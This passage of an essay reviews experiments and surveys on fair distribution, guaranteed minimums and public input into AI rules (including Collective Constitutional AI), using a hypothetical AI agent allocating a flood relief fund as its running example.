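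The six patterns did not include a guaranteed minimum, so this study also had a menu problem. Consider a student who wanted nobody below the poverty line and otherwise wanted the highest average. If the line was 10,000 dollars, every distribution would meet it, so she would choose the one with the higher average in each comparison, and the researchers would classify her as strongly maximizing efficiency. If the line was 15,000 dollars, she would reject the most unequal distributions and fit their pattern for moderately maximizing efficiency. We therefore cannot determine from this study how many students wanted a guaranteed minimum.

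Its poverty lines provide a more direct test. In the three most unequal distributions, the poorest fifth earned more than 10,000 dollars but less than 15,000. Raising the line classified them as poor without changing anyone's income. If students cared mainly about a minimum, their ratings should have fallen sharply. The ratings fell only slightly, and the drop was statistically significant among women but not among white men.

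One explanation is that the ratings had little room to fall. Even when the line was 10,000 dollars and nobody was poor, 42 percent of students gave the richest of the three unequal societies a 0 or a 1. Out of a possible 30 points for the three societies, the strongest supporters of efficiency gave an average of 16.75, while the students who fit Rawls's pattern gave 4.93. Many people therefore still care a great deal about inequality when everyone has enough, and they disagree with one another about it, which is the best reason for an agent to leave that question to them.

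### When needs are costly

People who choose a minimum behind a veil of ignorance are partly insuring themselves. In 2013, Alexander Cappelen and colleagues tested how people share when they know that someone else is the needy one. Students in Norway and Germany, two of the world's richest countries, earned money in an experiment with students in Uganda and Tanzania, two of the poorest, and then decided how to share it. Sometimes they had to weigh a Ugandan student's need, which a dollar would go much further to meet, against the claim of the Norwegian student who had earned it.

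How people divided the money depended heavily on what they had earned. Need mattered a lot to some participants and much less to others, while nationality by itself made little difference. People also tended to favor principles that benefited themselves. These results suggest that support for a minimum depends on whose money pays for it. The flood fund is an easy case because no household earned it. An agent distributing workers' pooled wages would face stronger objections.

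People also give need less support when one person needs more than everyone else. In a laboratory experiment that Bernhard Kittel and colleagues reported in 2020, participants needed different amounts, and groups met needs less often when they exceeded an equal share. Suppose that three people have 24 units to divide. Giving 6 units to someone who needs 6 leaves the others with 9 each, more than an equal share of 8. Giving 12 to someone who needs 12 leaves them with only 6 each, so their sense that equal shares are fair gives them a reason to object. In the flooded city, an equal share is 3,000 dollars, and a family with a member on dialysis might need 9,000. The residents who voted for a guaranteed minimum may have been thinking of basic food such as rice. A city should therefore ask about expensive needs separately, and an agent should not assume that people who support feeding everyone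 also support meeting those needs.

People also distinguish among kinds of need. In two studies published in 2023, Alexander Bauer and colleagues asked participants about needs for survival, a decent life, belonging and autonomy. Participants considered survival the most important and autonomy the least, and made broadly consistent choices when distributing goods. This supports a minimum that begins with food and shelter. It doesn't settle the choice between medicine and shelter, because both are needs for survival. The low ranking of autonomy also fits poorly with a limit on domination, although participants were judging people's needs, not how much power an official should have.

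In an earlier study by members of the same group, German adults divided firewood between two imaginary people, one of whom sometimes needed more heat. They gave the needier person fewer logs if that person had caused the need, but still compensated for part of it. This fits Knight's objection to rewarding arsonists, but also suggests that many people would not leave them to freeze.

### Letting an AI distribute the money

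Researchers at DeepMind used similar games in 2022 and 2023 to study rules for AI systems. These were narrow systems built for simple games, very different from today's agents, and the studies are now useful mainly as evidence about people.

In the 2022 study, Raphael Koster and colleagues had groups of four play an investment game. Players began with unequal numbers of coins and chose how many to put into a common fund, which grew by 60 percent before a rule divided it among them. A reinforcement learning system, which improves by trial and error, searched for the rule that would win the most votes. Players then tried its rule and one designed by people, and voted for the one they preferred.

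A two-player example shows how the rival rules divide a fund. Ann has 10 coins and contributes 5, while Ben has 2 and contributes both, and the fund grows from 7 coins to 11.2. An egalitarian rule gives each of them 5.6. A libertarian rule pays them in proportion to the number of coins they contributed, so Ann gets 8 and Ben gets 3.2. A liberal egalitarian rule pays them in proportion to the fraction of their own coins they contributed. Ann gave half and Ben gave everything, so Ann gets about 3.7 and Ben about 7.5.

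The AI's rule won a majority of votes against all three rivals. Like the liberal egalitarian rule, it made up for unequal starting positions, but it returned almost nothing to players who contributed little of what they had, so it guaranteed no minimum. Nobody was destitute, because players who withheld their coins still had them, but a system trained only to win votes could also return almost nothing to people who had nothing else. The study illustrates why a vote count alone should not set the rules for a welfare office.

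In 2023, Laura Weidinger and colleagues studied which principle people would choose for an AI assistant. In five studies with 2,508 participants, each person belonged to a group that harvested trees, in which some members had dense fields and others had sparse ones. The assistant could either maximize the group's total harvest, mostly by working in the dense fields, or prioritize the worst-off members. Some participants chose behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing which field they would have, while the rest knew their field.

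People who did not know their position chose to help the worst-off more often than people who did. They also mentioned fairness more often in explaining their choice, and neither their politics nor their attitude to risk adequately explained the choice. When they later learned their position and could choose again, they were more likely to keep their original principle, even when doing so left them somewhat worse off. Frohlich and Oppenheimer had also found no link between attitudes to risk and the desire for a floor. Together these findings count against the idea that people choosing behind a veil are only being cautious about their own prospects.

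Participants could choose only between helping the worst-off and maximizing the total, so this result does not show that they favored the difference principle, which almost none of the student groups in the earlier experiments had chosen. Anyone who wanted only a guaranteed minimum would probably also have chosen to help the worst-off, because maximizing the total protected nobody. The study is good evidence that people want an AI system to protect those at the bottom, but it does not show how far they think that protection should go.

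### The experiment with language models as participants

In *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)*, Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026) repeated Frohlich and Oppenheimer's experiment with groups of language models playing university students. The agents ranked the same principles, practiced on income tables, spoke in turn and tried to reach unanimity. Their payments were symbolic. The researchers compared 33 groups of agents with 34 of the original human groups, then varied the models and the language that described the agents' roles.

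| Groups | Highest minimum | Highest average | Floor constraint | Range limit | No agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 1 | 1 | 23 | 2 | 7 |
| AI agents, main comparison | 0 | 1 | 29 | 0 | 3 |
| Chinese models | 14 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 4 |
| American models | 4 | 2 | 21 | 0 | 6 |
| Roles in English | 0 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 4 |
| Roles in Mandarin | 1 | 0 | 27 | 0 | 6 |
| Roles in Spanish | 0 | 0 | 17 | 2 | 15 |

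Deck and colleagues conclude that AI groups agree more readily than human groups, since 9 percent of the AI groups failed to reach agreement, compared with 21 percent of the human groups. This comparison is unfair to the humans, because the seven human groups that failed must have been the Warsaw groups that had only five minutes to talk. No other groups in the original experiments failed. Among the groups that did agree, 29 of 30 AI groups and 23 of 27 human groups chose a floor constraint, so the AI groups were still somewhat more uniform in their choices.

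They were also less dependable than the main comparison suggests. Groups of Chinese models chose the highest minimum almost as often as they chose a floor constraint, and agents whose roles were in Spanish failed to agree in 15 of 34 groups. *Justice After Identity* suggests that language models could help people reason impartially, because a model has no single class, race, gender or nationality but has learned from people with many. If that made a model impartial in the way the veil is supposed to, translating its role into Spanish should not change the results so much.

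The Chinese and American models disagreed mostly about what should happen above a minimum. Of the 33 groups from each country, 29 Chinese and 25 American groups chose either the highest minimum or a floor constraint, both of which are meant to protect the poorest. In the flooded city, either rule would usually get food to every family, provided the floor was high enough to cover it. But the two rules would spend the other 4 million dollars differently, so a city that let its agent choose the rule could end up applying a different theory of justice if it changed suppliers.

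## Finding where agreement ends across countries

The students in these experiments were young and educated, and most lived in rich countries. An AI system may have users anywhere, so a developer also needs to know what whole populations think.

In 2018, the economists Ingvild Almås, Alexander Cappelen, Erik Sørensen and Bertil Tungodden ran the largest study of disagreement about fair shares. They had more than 65,000 people in 60 countries decide how to divide real money between two strangers. In *Fairness Across the World* (2025), they found that fairness views vary widely between countries, mostly because people disagree about whether inequality caused by luck is fair. The Quarterly Journal of Economics published the study in September 2026.

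### Dividing a bonus in 60 countries

The researchers hired workers through an online marketplace and put them in pairs. One worker in each pair got a $6 bonus and the other got nothing. The polling company Gallup asked members of the public, who had nothing to gain or lose, whether to redistribute the bonus. One group learned that a lottery had picked the winner, and a second group learned that the winner had done more work. Both groups could leave the bonus alone, split it into $4.50 and $1.50, or give each worker $3. A third group also decided about lottery winners, but half of any money they took from the winner was lost, so the workers could end up with $3.60 and $1.20 or with $2 each.

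For workers who end up with *x* and *y* dollars, the researchers measured inequality as |*x* − *y*| / (*x* + *y*). This is 1 if the winner keeps everything, 0.5 if the winner keeps three-quarters and 0 if the two are equal. Average inequality was 0.259 higher when the winner had done more work than when the winner had been lucky, so the loser got about 78 cents less. Making sharing costly raised inequality by only 0.050. Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2020) had presented the first results at a workshop, in *Fairness Across the World*.

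*Attitudes to inequality* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three fairness views. Egalitarians think neither luck nor performance justifies unequal pay. Meritocrats accept inequality due to performance but not luck. Libertarians accept both, provided the procedure was fair.

Each participant saw only one version of the task, so the researchers worked out the share of people holding each view by comparing groups. Suppose 80 percent of people in a country let the winner keep more when she has worked harder, and 30 percent do so when she has won a lottery. The 20 percent who equalize pay despite the difference in work are egalitarians. The 30 percent who accept even a lottery result are libertarians, and the remaining 50 percent are meritocrats.

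The table shows how four countries ranked among the 60 in the first results. A rank of 1 means that people in that country left the two workers closest to equal.

| Country | Rank when luck picked the winner | Rank when work picked the winner | How much the reason mattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1 | 9 | Fourth most of 60 |
| United States | 28 | 57 | Eleventh most |
| India | 58 | 36 | Least |
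| China | 60 | 58 | Second least |

Norway has far more egalitarians and far fewer libertarians than the United States, but the two have similar shares of meritocrats. Tungodden still calls Norway a meritocratic country, not an egalitarian one, in Science Norway's *Which inequalities do people think are okay?* China and India have few meritocrats, and AlphaGalileo's *Luck or merit?* reports that majorities in both opposed redistributing gains from luck. Il Sole 24 Ore's *A global geography of justice* puts the worldwide shares at about 50 percent meritocrats, 30 percent egalitarians and just under 20 percent libertarians. It also says that only 35 to 40 percent of people in China accept inequality from luck, which conflicts with the majority AlphaGalileo reports, so its figures are rough at best.

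The Chinese result may partly reflect reluctance to interfere. Belguise, Huang and Mo (2024), in *Non-Meritocrats or Choice-Reluctant Meritocrats?*, gave a similar task to students at elite universities in China and France. Half of the students were shown a starting division of 12 units of money for the winner and none for the loser, and the other half were shown 7 and 5. Chinese students left the division alone more often than French students from both starting points. The Chinese students who did change it gave losers more when luck had decided the winner, and they gave about as much as French students did when the winner had started with all 12 units.

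A convinced libertarian would also leave both divisions alone, so comparing responses to different starting points can't show whether students acted from conviction or reluctance. Belguise and her colleagues think reluctance is the better explanation because the Chinese students responded as strongely as the French to cases where merit was unclear, such as unequal opportunities. The reluctance was also greatest among children of workers and farmers, and absent among students whose families had closer ties to private business. The students may not be typical of China, but the same confusion could easily arise in the flooded city, where an agent that shows residents a finished plan and invites changes may mistake their silence for approval.

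The three views also make people look more divided than they are. Someone who gives a lottery winner $4.50 and the loser $1.50 doesn't fit neatly into any of the three views. *Just Cheap Talk?* (Hufe and Weishaar, 2025) found that most people hold intermediate positions. *Are Elites Meritocratic and Efficiency-Seeking?* (Preuss, Reyes and colleagues, 2025) tested 271 MBA students at Cornell University and could not match 44 percent of them to a single view. Many of these unmatched students took some of a lucky winner's bonus, but not enough to make the workers' earnings equal.

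The MBA students also differed from other Americans. When luck decided the winner, they left the loser an average of about $1.71 out of $6, compared with the equivalent of $2.13 in four representative samples. They also responded much more to costs, which raised inequality by 0.21 among them but have little effect on representative American samples. An AI company that asked only its own managers what seems fair could get a similarly unrepresentative answer.

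As far as the participants knew, none of the workers in these experiments was in need. Both workers in each pair got a basic payment for the job, and missing a 6-dollar bonus would not leave either of them hungry. The task therefore measures disagreement about the 4 million dollars left in the flood fund after 2 million has paid for the minimum, not about the minimum itself. A participant who let a lottery winner keep everything might still want the city to feed a stranger. In a separate survey, reported by Science Norway, at most 20 percent of Chinese respondents were libertarians in the stronger sense that they thought the government should not redistribute income at all. That is a large minority, but much smaller than the majority who let the lucky winner keep the whole bonus.

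### The old, the sick and the unemployed

The International Social Survey Programme (ISSP), a group of research institutes that ask the same questions in dozens of countries, tests support for a guaranteed minimum more directly. Its surveys on the role of government ask whether the state should provide health care for the sick and a decent standard of living for the old and the unemployed. They also ask whether it should reduce income differences between rich and poor. In 2006 and 2016, support for looking after the sick and the old was very high in nearly every country, often above 90 percent. Reducing income differences was generally less popular, although majorities in most countries favored it.

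The evidence for a shared guaranteed minimum is weaker because agreement does not extend to the unemployed. In the United States in 2006, about nine in ten people thought the government should provide for the old and the sick, but only about half thought it should provide for the unemployed. About half also wanted it to reduce income differences, so a minimum for the unemployed was no more widely accepted than greater equality. Opinion can also change a great deal over time. In Britain, support for providing for the unemployed fell from roughly eight in ten people in the mid-1980s to little more than half two decades later.

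The sociologist Wim van Oorschot found that people across Europe were consistently most concerned about the living conditions of the old, followed by the sick and disabled, then the unemployed, and finally immigrants. They seem to consider whether a person could have avoided needing help and whether that person belongs to their own group. Agreement therefore starts to break down over the guaranteed minimum itself, before the question of how to share what is left.

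The European Social Survey's *Europeans receptive to new welfare policy ideas* gives more detail from 23 countries in 2016/17. The survey asked what should happen to the benefit of an unemployed person who refuses a job because it pays less than their last one. About 26 percent of respondents would leave the benefit alone, 34 percent would cut a small part of it, 21 percent would halve it and 19 percent would stop it completely. So roughly four in five would leave the person something. But the question didn't mention the size of the benefit, so halving it might leave someone comfortable or without enough food.

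In the European Social Survey of 2018 and 2019, large majorities agreed that a fair society takes care of people who are poor and in need, regardless of what they give back, and that hard-working people should earn more than others. Opinion was much more divided on whether a fair society distributes income and wealth equally. These answers closely fit the two-part proposal. Yet two years earlier, about 74 percent of respondents wanted to cut the benefit of someone who refused a lower-paid job, which makes help depend at least partly on what people give back. Many Europeans apparently accept unconditional help as a general principle but add a condition when they picture the person receiving it.

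A universal basic income is another test of the principle, because it pays everyone enough for essential living costs whether or not they work. Support in 2016/17 ranged from 33.9 percent in Norway to 80.4 percent in Lithuania. It was also above 60 percent in Russia, Hungary, Israel, Slovenia and Portugal, but low in Sweden and Switzerland. The question described a scheme that would replace many existing benefits, so Norwegians had more to lose than Lithuanians, and their lower support doesn't show that they care less about a minimum. The survey's researchers concluded that people welcome a basic income as an improvement in social welfare, not as a replacement for a system that works well.

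Switzerland also shows that survey answers can differ from votes. In a referendum in June 2016, about 23 percent of voters supported a basic income. In the survey a few months later, at least 33.9 percent of Swiss respondents favored one, since that was the figure for Norway, the country with the lowest support. The voters were a different group, and they had just been through a campaign about how much the scheme might pay and cost. Still, the gap of about 11 points or more is a reason to distrust support for a minimum whose details haven't been specified.

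Much of this evidence is about ten years old. The European Social Survey has included its full set of welfare questions only in 2008/09 and 2016/17, although every round includes a question on whether the government should reduce income differences. The ISSP scheduled its next survey on the role of government for 2026, and its results usually take a couple of years to appear. A developer writing rules today would need to ask new survey questions to find out whether the pandemic, inflation or job losses blamed on AI have changed people's minds about the unemployed.

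### Whether the minimum stops at the border

In the 2016/17 survey, fewer than 10 percent of Europeans said immigrants should never have access to the welfare state, but only 9 percent would grant full access on arrival. About 43 percent would wait until immigrants had lived in the country and paid taxes for at least a year, and 29 percent until they became citizens. The researchers found no evidence that the refugee crisis had increased opposition since 2008/09. In Portugal, support for access on arrival rose from 9.6 to 20.3 percent.

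Most people in the flooded city might therefore want newcomers to wait for a housing allowance. But the survey asked about all social benefits and services, not about food and shelter in an emergency. Someone who would make an immigrant wait a year for unemployment pay could still want that immigrant's family rescued from a roof. An agent should ask the city about the benefits and feed the family in the meantime.

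Europeans were more generous toward poor people in other EU countries. About 67 percent supported an EU-wide scheme to guarantee the poor a minimum standard of living, and support fell below half only in Austria and the Netherlands. It exceeded 80 percent in Portugal, Spain, Slovenia, Lithuania, Italy and Hungary, where some respondents may have expected their own country to gain.

Self-interest can't explain support for plans that would cost their supporters money. Fabre, Douenne and Mattauch (2025), in *Majority support for global redistributive and climate policies*, asked 8,000 people in the United States, France, Germany, Spain and Britain about a Global Climate Scheme. The scheme would sell companies a limited number of permits to emit carbon and divide the proceeds equally among all the world's adults. The researchers told respondents that a typical person in their country would lose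 money. Even so, 54 percent of Americans and 76 percent of Europeans supported it.

Fabre and his colleagues checked whether people said they supported the climate scheme only to look generous. Some respondents saw a list of policies and said how many they supported, without saying which. Others saw the same list with the scheme added. The difference between the two groups' average counts estimates support for the scheme without requiring anyone to admit opposing it. This estimate was not significantly lower than the support people stated when asked directly. The researchers also asked people to sign a petition whose results would go to their head of state's office. In Europe, 69 percent were willing to sign, and in the United States the petition made no significant difference.

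This is strong evidence that many people will accept a cost to help foreigners, but weaker evidence that they want a worldwide minimum. Respondents' comments suggested that they liked the scheme more because it was international and helped the climate than because it reduced poverty. Majorities would increase foreign aid only on certain conditions, such as that it is well spent and that other rich countries also give more. In the same paper, 69 percent of Americans and 84 percent of Europeans supported a global tax on millionaires, and the typical respondent would send 30 percent of the revenue to low-income countries.

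In *Public Acceptance of International Redistribution in High-Income Countries*, Fabre (2025) surveyed 12,001 people in eleven countries, including Japan, Russia and Saudi Arabia. Hardly anyone mentioned global inequality before he raised the subject, and most were more worried about the cost of living. When he asked respondents to divide the revenue from a global wealth tax among five uses, 87 percent gave something to public services in low-income countries, but the average share was 17.5 percent, slightly less than the 20 percent an equal split would give. Most respondents agreed that helping countries in need is the right thing to do, but only a minority thought rich countries had a historical responsibility to help.

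When Fabre asked whose interests people have in mind when they vote, 45 percent said they vote for the good of all humans, or of humans and animals, and 32 percent said for the good of their compatriots. Many people, then, extend the minimum beyond their own country but give it lower priority there and attach more conditions. Majority support is also less secure in some countries than it appears. After reading about an invented negative campaign, people in the earlier study were 11 percentage points less likely to favor the climate scheme. A fall of that size would reduce its support in the United States to about 43 percent.

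### Questions that manufacture agreement

Some people agree with almost any statement that sounds reasonable, a tendency survey researchers call acquiescence. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser demonstrated it in an American experiment published in 1981. They gave half of the respondents the statement that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime, and about 60 percent agreed. They gave the other half the reverse, that social conditions are more to blame, and 57 percent agreed. Since the two halves were alike, at least one person in six would probably have agreed with both.

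This weakens the evidence from several of the most impressive majorities in favor of equality. Almås and colleagues asked participants how strongly they agreed or disagreed that the government should aim to reduce the economic differences between rich and poor. People in most countries largely agreed, with the United States the most striking exception. In a 29-country survey cited by Fabre and colleagues, 78 percent agreed that economic differences between rich and poor countries are too large, and only 5 percent disagreed. Acquiescence is unlikely to explain such a large gap, but people can consider the differences too large without supporting any particular way of reducing them.

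Wording also affects answers to questions that don't ask people to agree with a statement. In the United States, the General Social Survey has asked some people whether the country spends too little on "welfare" and others the same question about "assistance to the poor". Tom Smith reported in 1987 that support for more spending was on average 39 points higher for assistance to the poor. "Welfare" probably makes many Americans picture someone who could work and doesn't, as the question about refusing a job does more openly. Welfare can also include programs that respondents don't think of as help for the poor, but that hardly explains a 39-point gap. A survey that asked only about "people in need" would find a broad consensus, but an agent acting on it could surprise the same respondents by paying people they had never pictured.

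A survey question can also leave out a policy's cost. Fabre and his colleagues analyzed a 2021 survey that asked 40,680 people in 20 countries about two climate policies. One was a worldwide limit on emissions, divided among countries as tradable shares, and the other was a carbon tax that would pay for a global basic income. Both would move the same money between rich and poor if countries received shares in proportion to their populations and passed the revenue on to their citizens. But the question about the limit didn't say how the shares would be divided, while the one about the tax gave the average cost and the size of the payment. In high-income countries, support for the tax was 28 points lower. Fabre and his colleagues note that people may also consider a limit more effective than a tax, so the missing cost probably explains only part of the difference.

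When the ISSP asks about government spending, it tries to reduce this problem by reminding people that "much more" might require a tax increase. Its questions about the government's responsibility for the old, the sick and the unemployed have no such reminder. The near-unanimous support for the old and the sick would probably survive one, but the much narrower American support for the unemployed might not.

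Researchers can also enlarge a majority after the survey by leaving out people who are indifferent. In high-income countries, 64 percent of people supported the worldwide limit on emissions, but the figure was 84 percent when indifferent people were excluded. This implies that about 24 percent were indifferent and only 12 percent opposed the limit, since 64 / (64 + 12) is about 84 percent. Fabre and his colleagues call the lower figure "absolute support" and the higher one "relative support". In his later survey, Fabre uses "support" only for absolute support and calls relative support "acceptance". The distinction matters for an AI system because a person who is indifferent to a policy has not endorsed it and may object once it makes them worse off.

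A better test of the minimum would therefore name the people it covers, including some unpopular ones, and say roughly what it would cost each taxpayer. It would also include a neutral answer option and reverse the statement for half the respondents. Such a test would almost certainly find less agreement than the surveys so far, but a developer could rely more on the result.

### What is agreed and what is disputed

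The table sorts the main claims by how much agreement remains once people know who benefits and what it costs. The evidence on unemployment benefits, immigrants and a basic income comes only from Europe and a few neighboring countries.

| Claim | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The government should provide for the old and the sick | Agreed | Support is often above 90 percent, though without a stated cost |
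| A person who refuses a lower-paid job should keep some benefit | Agreed in Europe | About four in five would not stop it completely |
| Immigrants should eventually qualify for benefits | Agreed in Europe | Fewer than 10 percent would exclude them permanently |
| Society should help people in need whatever they give back | Agreed only in name | Most Europeans would still cut the benefit of someone who refuses a job |
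| The government should reduce income differences | Agreed only in name in many countries | People favor the general aim but disagree about which differences are unfair |
| Rich countries should help poor ones | Agreed in principle, weakly | People attach conditions and give it low priority |
| The government should provide for the unemployed | Disputed | Only about half of Americans agreed in 2006 |
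| Everyone should receive a basic income | Disputed | Support ranges from 33.9 to 80.4 percent |
| Immigrants should qualify as soon as they arrive | Disputed | Only 9 percent would grant full access on arrival |
| A lucky winner should share the gains | Disputed | Norwegians usually share them, while majorities in China and India do not |
| People who produce more should earn more | Disputed | Meritocrats and libertarians accept this, but egalitarians do not |

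## Collecting principles from the public

A survey can show that people accept a guaranteed minimum only if a researcher thinks to ask about it. Developers can instead invite people to propose rules for an AI system and vote on one another's proposals. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that works on public input into technology, tried this in 2023. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth et al., 2024) describes how about a thousand Americans produced 75 principles, which the researchers used to train a language model. The list includes principles against slavery and AI rule over people, but none that mentions a minimum standard of living.

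### From 1,127 statements to 75 principles

A survey company recruited 1,002 adults who roughly matched the American population in age, gender, income and region. The researchers accepted only people who had read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because pilot participants without that background had often submitted off-topic statements. About 42 percent of Americans had not heard of ChatGPT that spring, so the screening left out a large part of the public.

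Participants used Polis, an open-source website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. The researchers supplied 21 statements as examples, seven of them based on the constitution Anthropic was then using. Participants had to vote 30 times before adding a statement. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

Moderators at the Collective Intelligence Project cut the list to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks, and statements they considered irrelevant or technically impossible. For example, they rejected a rule that the AI should report illegal activity, because the model had no way to report anything. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, the company's October 2023 announcement of the experiment, acknowledges that some of these decisions were subjective and that reasonable people could disagree with them.

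The average participant voted on only 34 of the 275 statements. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) describes this as a common problem with such exercises, since it leaves most people's views on most statements unknown. Polis still had enough votes to sort participants by how they voted, and it found two opinion groups.

The researchers then ranked the statements by how well both groups liked them and worked down the list until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. They merged similar statements and reworded each one as an instruction for comparing two answers. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful."

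### How the consensus score works

Huang and colleagues ranked the statements by group-aware consensus, a score that multiplies together the rates at which each opinion group agrees. For a statement *s* and opinion groups *g*, the formula is

GAC(*s*) = ∏ P(agree | *g*, *s*)

where P is the estimated chance that a random member of group *g* votes "agree". A score of 1 means that everyone agrees, and a score of 0 means that nobody in at least one group does. Size makes no difference, so a large group cannot outvote a small one. Votes to pass count against a statement just as votes to disagree do.

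The lowest score among the statements in the constitution was 0.723. With two groups, that corresponds to about 85 percent agreement in each. The table shows invented results near the cut-off.

| Group A agrees | Group B agrees | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 0.720 | Fails |
| 90% | 81% | 0.729 | Passes |
| 85% | 85% | 0.7225 | Fails |
| 100% | 73% | 0.730 | Passes |

The last two rows are awkward for a method meant to protect dissenters. It admits a statement that 27 percent of one group won't endorse but excludes one that 85 percent of both groups endorse. The cut-off is also arbitrary, since it was based on the length of Anthropic's constitution, and a longer constitution would have let in more of the public's statements. The median score was 0.70, so more than half of the statements failed, including many with broad support.

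Multiplying also stops working when there are many groups. Suppose a developer treated each of 60 countries as a group, and 90 percent of people in every country agreed that nobody should starve. The score would be 0.9⁶⁰, or about 0.002. To reach 0.723, the statement would need about 99.5 percent agreement in every country, which hardly any moral claim gets. This is a practical problem because the Collective Intelligence Project has since begun Global Dialogues, a series of surveys about AI with participants in dozens of countries.

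One alternative is to take the 60th root of the product, which gives a kind of average. But if 59 countries agreed at 95 percent and one at 20 percent, the result would still be about 0.93, and the dissenting country would have almost no influence. Using the lowest country's rate is better, since it would give 0.90 in the first case and 0.20 in the second. But if true agreement were 90 percent everywhere and the developer polled 100 people per country, the lowest of the 60 results would typically be about 83 percent by chance, so the cut-off has to allow for sampling error.

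Using the lowest rate also gives every country a veto. A rule against unchecked leaders could fail worldwide because of India, where Pew found that most people approved of such leaders. Neither method does much to protect very small minorities. Newcomers who made up 3 percent of the flooded city would probably not form their own opinion group, so a rule that excluded them from aid could still get a high score.

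### The two models

Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's. Everything else was the same, including the original training data, the number of training steps and the prompts. Both models were about the size of Claude Instant, a small model of the time, so the results are useful for comparing the constitutions but are weak evidence of what current models can do.

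| Measure | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge questions | 72.3% correct | 72.4% correct |
| School mathematics | 85.6% correct | 85.2% correct |
| Helpfulness rating | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness rating | 0 | 22 |

The ratings come from people who compared answers from two models and chose the better one. They work like chess ratings, so a 22-point lead means raters would prefer the model trained on Anthropic's constitution only about 53 percent of the time. Huang and colleagues call this difference barely significant, while Anthropic's earlier announcement reported no significant difference.

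The clearest difference was in social bias. The researchers used a test with questions about people that the text doesn't give enough information to answer. For example, a story might mention an old man and a young man and ask which is forgetful, and a biased model would pick the old man. The public model showed less bias on all nine dimensions tested, including disability and socioeconomic status. The improvement on disability was especially large, perhaps because the public's constitution has a principle about being accessible to people with disabilities. The Collective Intelligence Project's *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* calls the outcome a success. But with only one model per constitution, it is hard to know whether another public's principles would also reduce bias.

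On political questions from Pew surveys, the public model was 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of every group of Americans, from very liberal to very conservative, than the other model was. Both models' answers were closer to liberals' than to conservatives'. Huang and colleagues think the public model scored lower because it more often declined to give an opinion, in line with its principles on impartiality, and a refusal does not resemble any survey respondent's answer.

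A lower score of this kind could be a good sign for neutrality above the floor, since an agent that takes no side on the last 4 million dollars should not sound like any group of voters. But the same model hedged about facts. When the researchers asked whether climate change is real, it said it did not make such judgments, but then reported the scientific consensus. A developer who trains a model to be impartial about shares of money would need to check that it still states plainly how many households have no water.

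None of these tests measured whether either model followed its constitution. The researchers also used the same training prompts for both models, which Anthropic later called a likely mistake because some of the public's principles may have had little to do with those prompts. Even if participants had written a principle about poverty, it could have had almost no effect on a model trained on few questions about poverty.

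### What the public kept and dropped

The table follows the statements that bear most directly on a distributive floor.

| The AI should ... | Who wrote it | In the final constitution? |
|---|---|---|
| not endorse torture, slavery or cruelty | Researchers | Yes |
| respect rights to freedom, equality and fair treatment | Researchers | Yes |
| never control, rule or lead humans | Participants | Yes |
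| not let a human come to harm through inaction | Participants | Yes |
| encourage the common good | Participants | Yes |
| put the common good above individual preferences or rights | Researchers | No |
| put individual liberty above collective welfare | Researchers | No |
| prioritize the needs of marginalized communities | Researchers | No |
| act in support of democracy | Researchers | No |

Huang and colleagues report that statements ranking the common good above individual rights failed, as did those ranking liberty above collective welfare, because the two opinion groups did not agree on them. Yet participants accepted one principle that encourages the common good and another that respects human autonomy. Maritain had noticed the same pattern among supporters of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

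This gives only weak support for an agent that takes no side above the minimum, because the statements covered far more than money. Someone could reject the first statement because she feared that an AI would override her right to free speech, and still want the flood fund to go entirely to the poorest tenants. The researchers also wrote both statements, so we cannot tell from the votes whether participants would have raised the issue themselves.

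The statement about marginalized communities comes closest of the nine to giving the worst-off priority. It is not in the constitution, so it presumably scored below the cut-off. That would fit Frohlich and Oppenheimer's finding that very few groups chose the highest minimum. But "marginalized" usually suggests race or sexuality as much as poverty, and many Americans would have had race or sexuality in mind when they voted on it.

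Several participants independently wrote that AI should not rule people, and the constitution includes their statements, merged into a single principle. It also rejects slavery and asks for respect for human autonomy. But it has no principle about people who use an AI to gain power over others, as the mayor would if he asked for a hidden switch to stop any family's payments. The seed statement about supporting democracy might have helped, but it presumably failed too. Some participants may have thought a chatbot should stay out of politics, even if they cared deeply about elections.

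### The missing minimum

Anthropic's own constitution did mention a minimum. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, which prints both texts, shows that the eighth principle in the company's version favored the answer most respectful of several rights, including the right to an "adequate standard of living". The company had taken these rights from Articles 21 to 27 of the Universal Declaration. If Anthropic had replaced its constitution with the public's, its models would have lost their only principle about a minimum.

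The public did not necessarily reject a guaranteed minimum. None of the 21 seed statements concerned food, housing or income, so participants would have had to raise the subject themselves. Neither the statements that Huang and colleagues list as merged nor their six examples of failed statements mention it. Someone may have proposed a minimum and lost the vote, moderators may have removed the proposal, or nobody may have made one. The vote data that the researchers released would help to settle this for statements that reached a vote, but not for those that moderators removed.

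The task made such a proposal unlikely. The website asked people to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!", and in 2023 a chatbot mostly wrote text. Someone who thinks every family should have enough to eat might not see how that applies to a program that drafts emails. If they had submitted that principle anyway, a moderator could reasonably have removed it as irrelevant, as moderators did with the statement about reporting crime. The same people might answer differently if asked about an AI agent with 6 million dollars to distribute.

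The principle about harm through inaction comes closest to filling the gap. It echoes the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, and an agent that left a flooded family without drinking water would clearly violate it. Unlike a minimum, it doesn't specify when the agent has done enough. Almost any spending prevents some harm, so an agent that took the principle literally could spend the whole fund on reducing ever smaller risks, leaving no money for the city to allocate.

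### Principles that people read differently

Another surviving principle is to choose the response most in accordance with "universal human equality" and with treating everyone equally well. In the flooded city, one resident could think this requires giving every household 3,000 dollars. Her neighbor could think it requires giving more to tenants who lost everything, because otherwise they end up worse off. Both could have voted for the principle, and an agent trained on it might favor equal shares even though nobody agreed to that.

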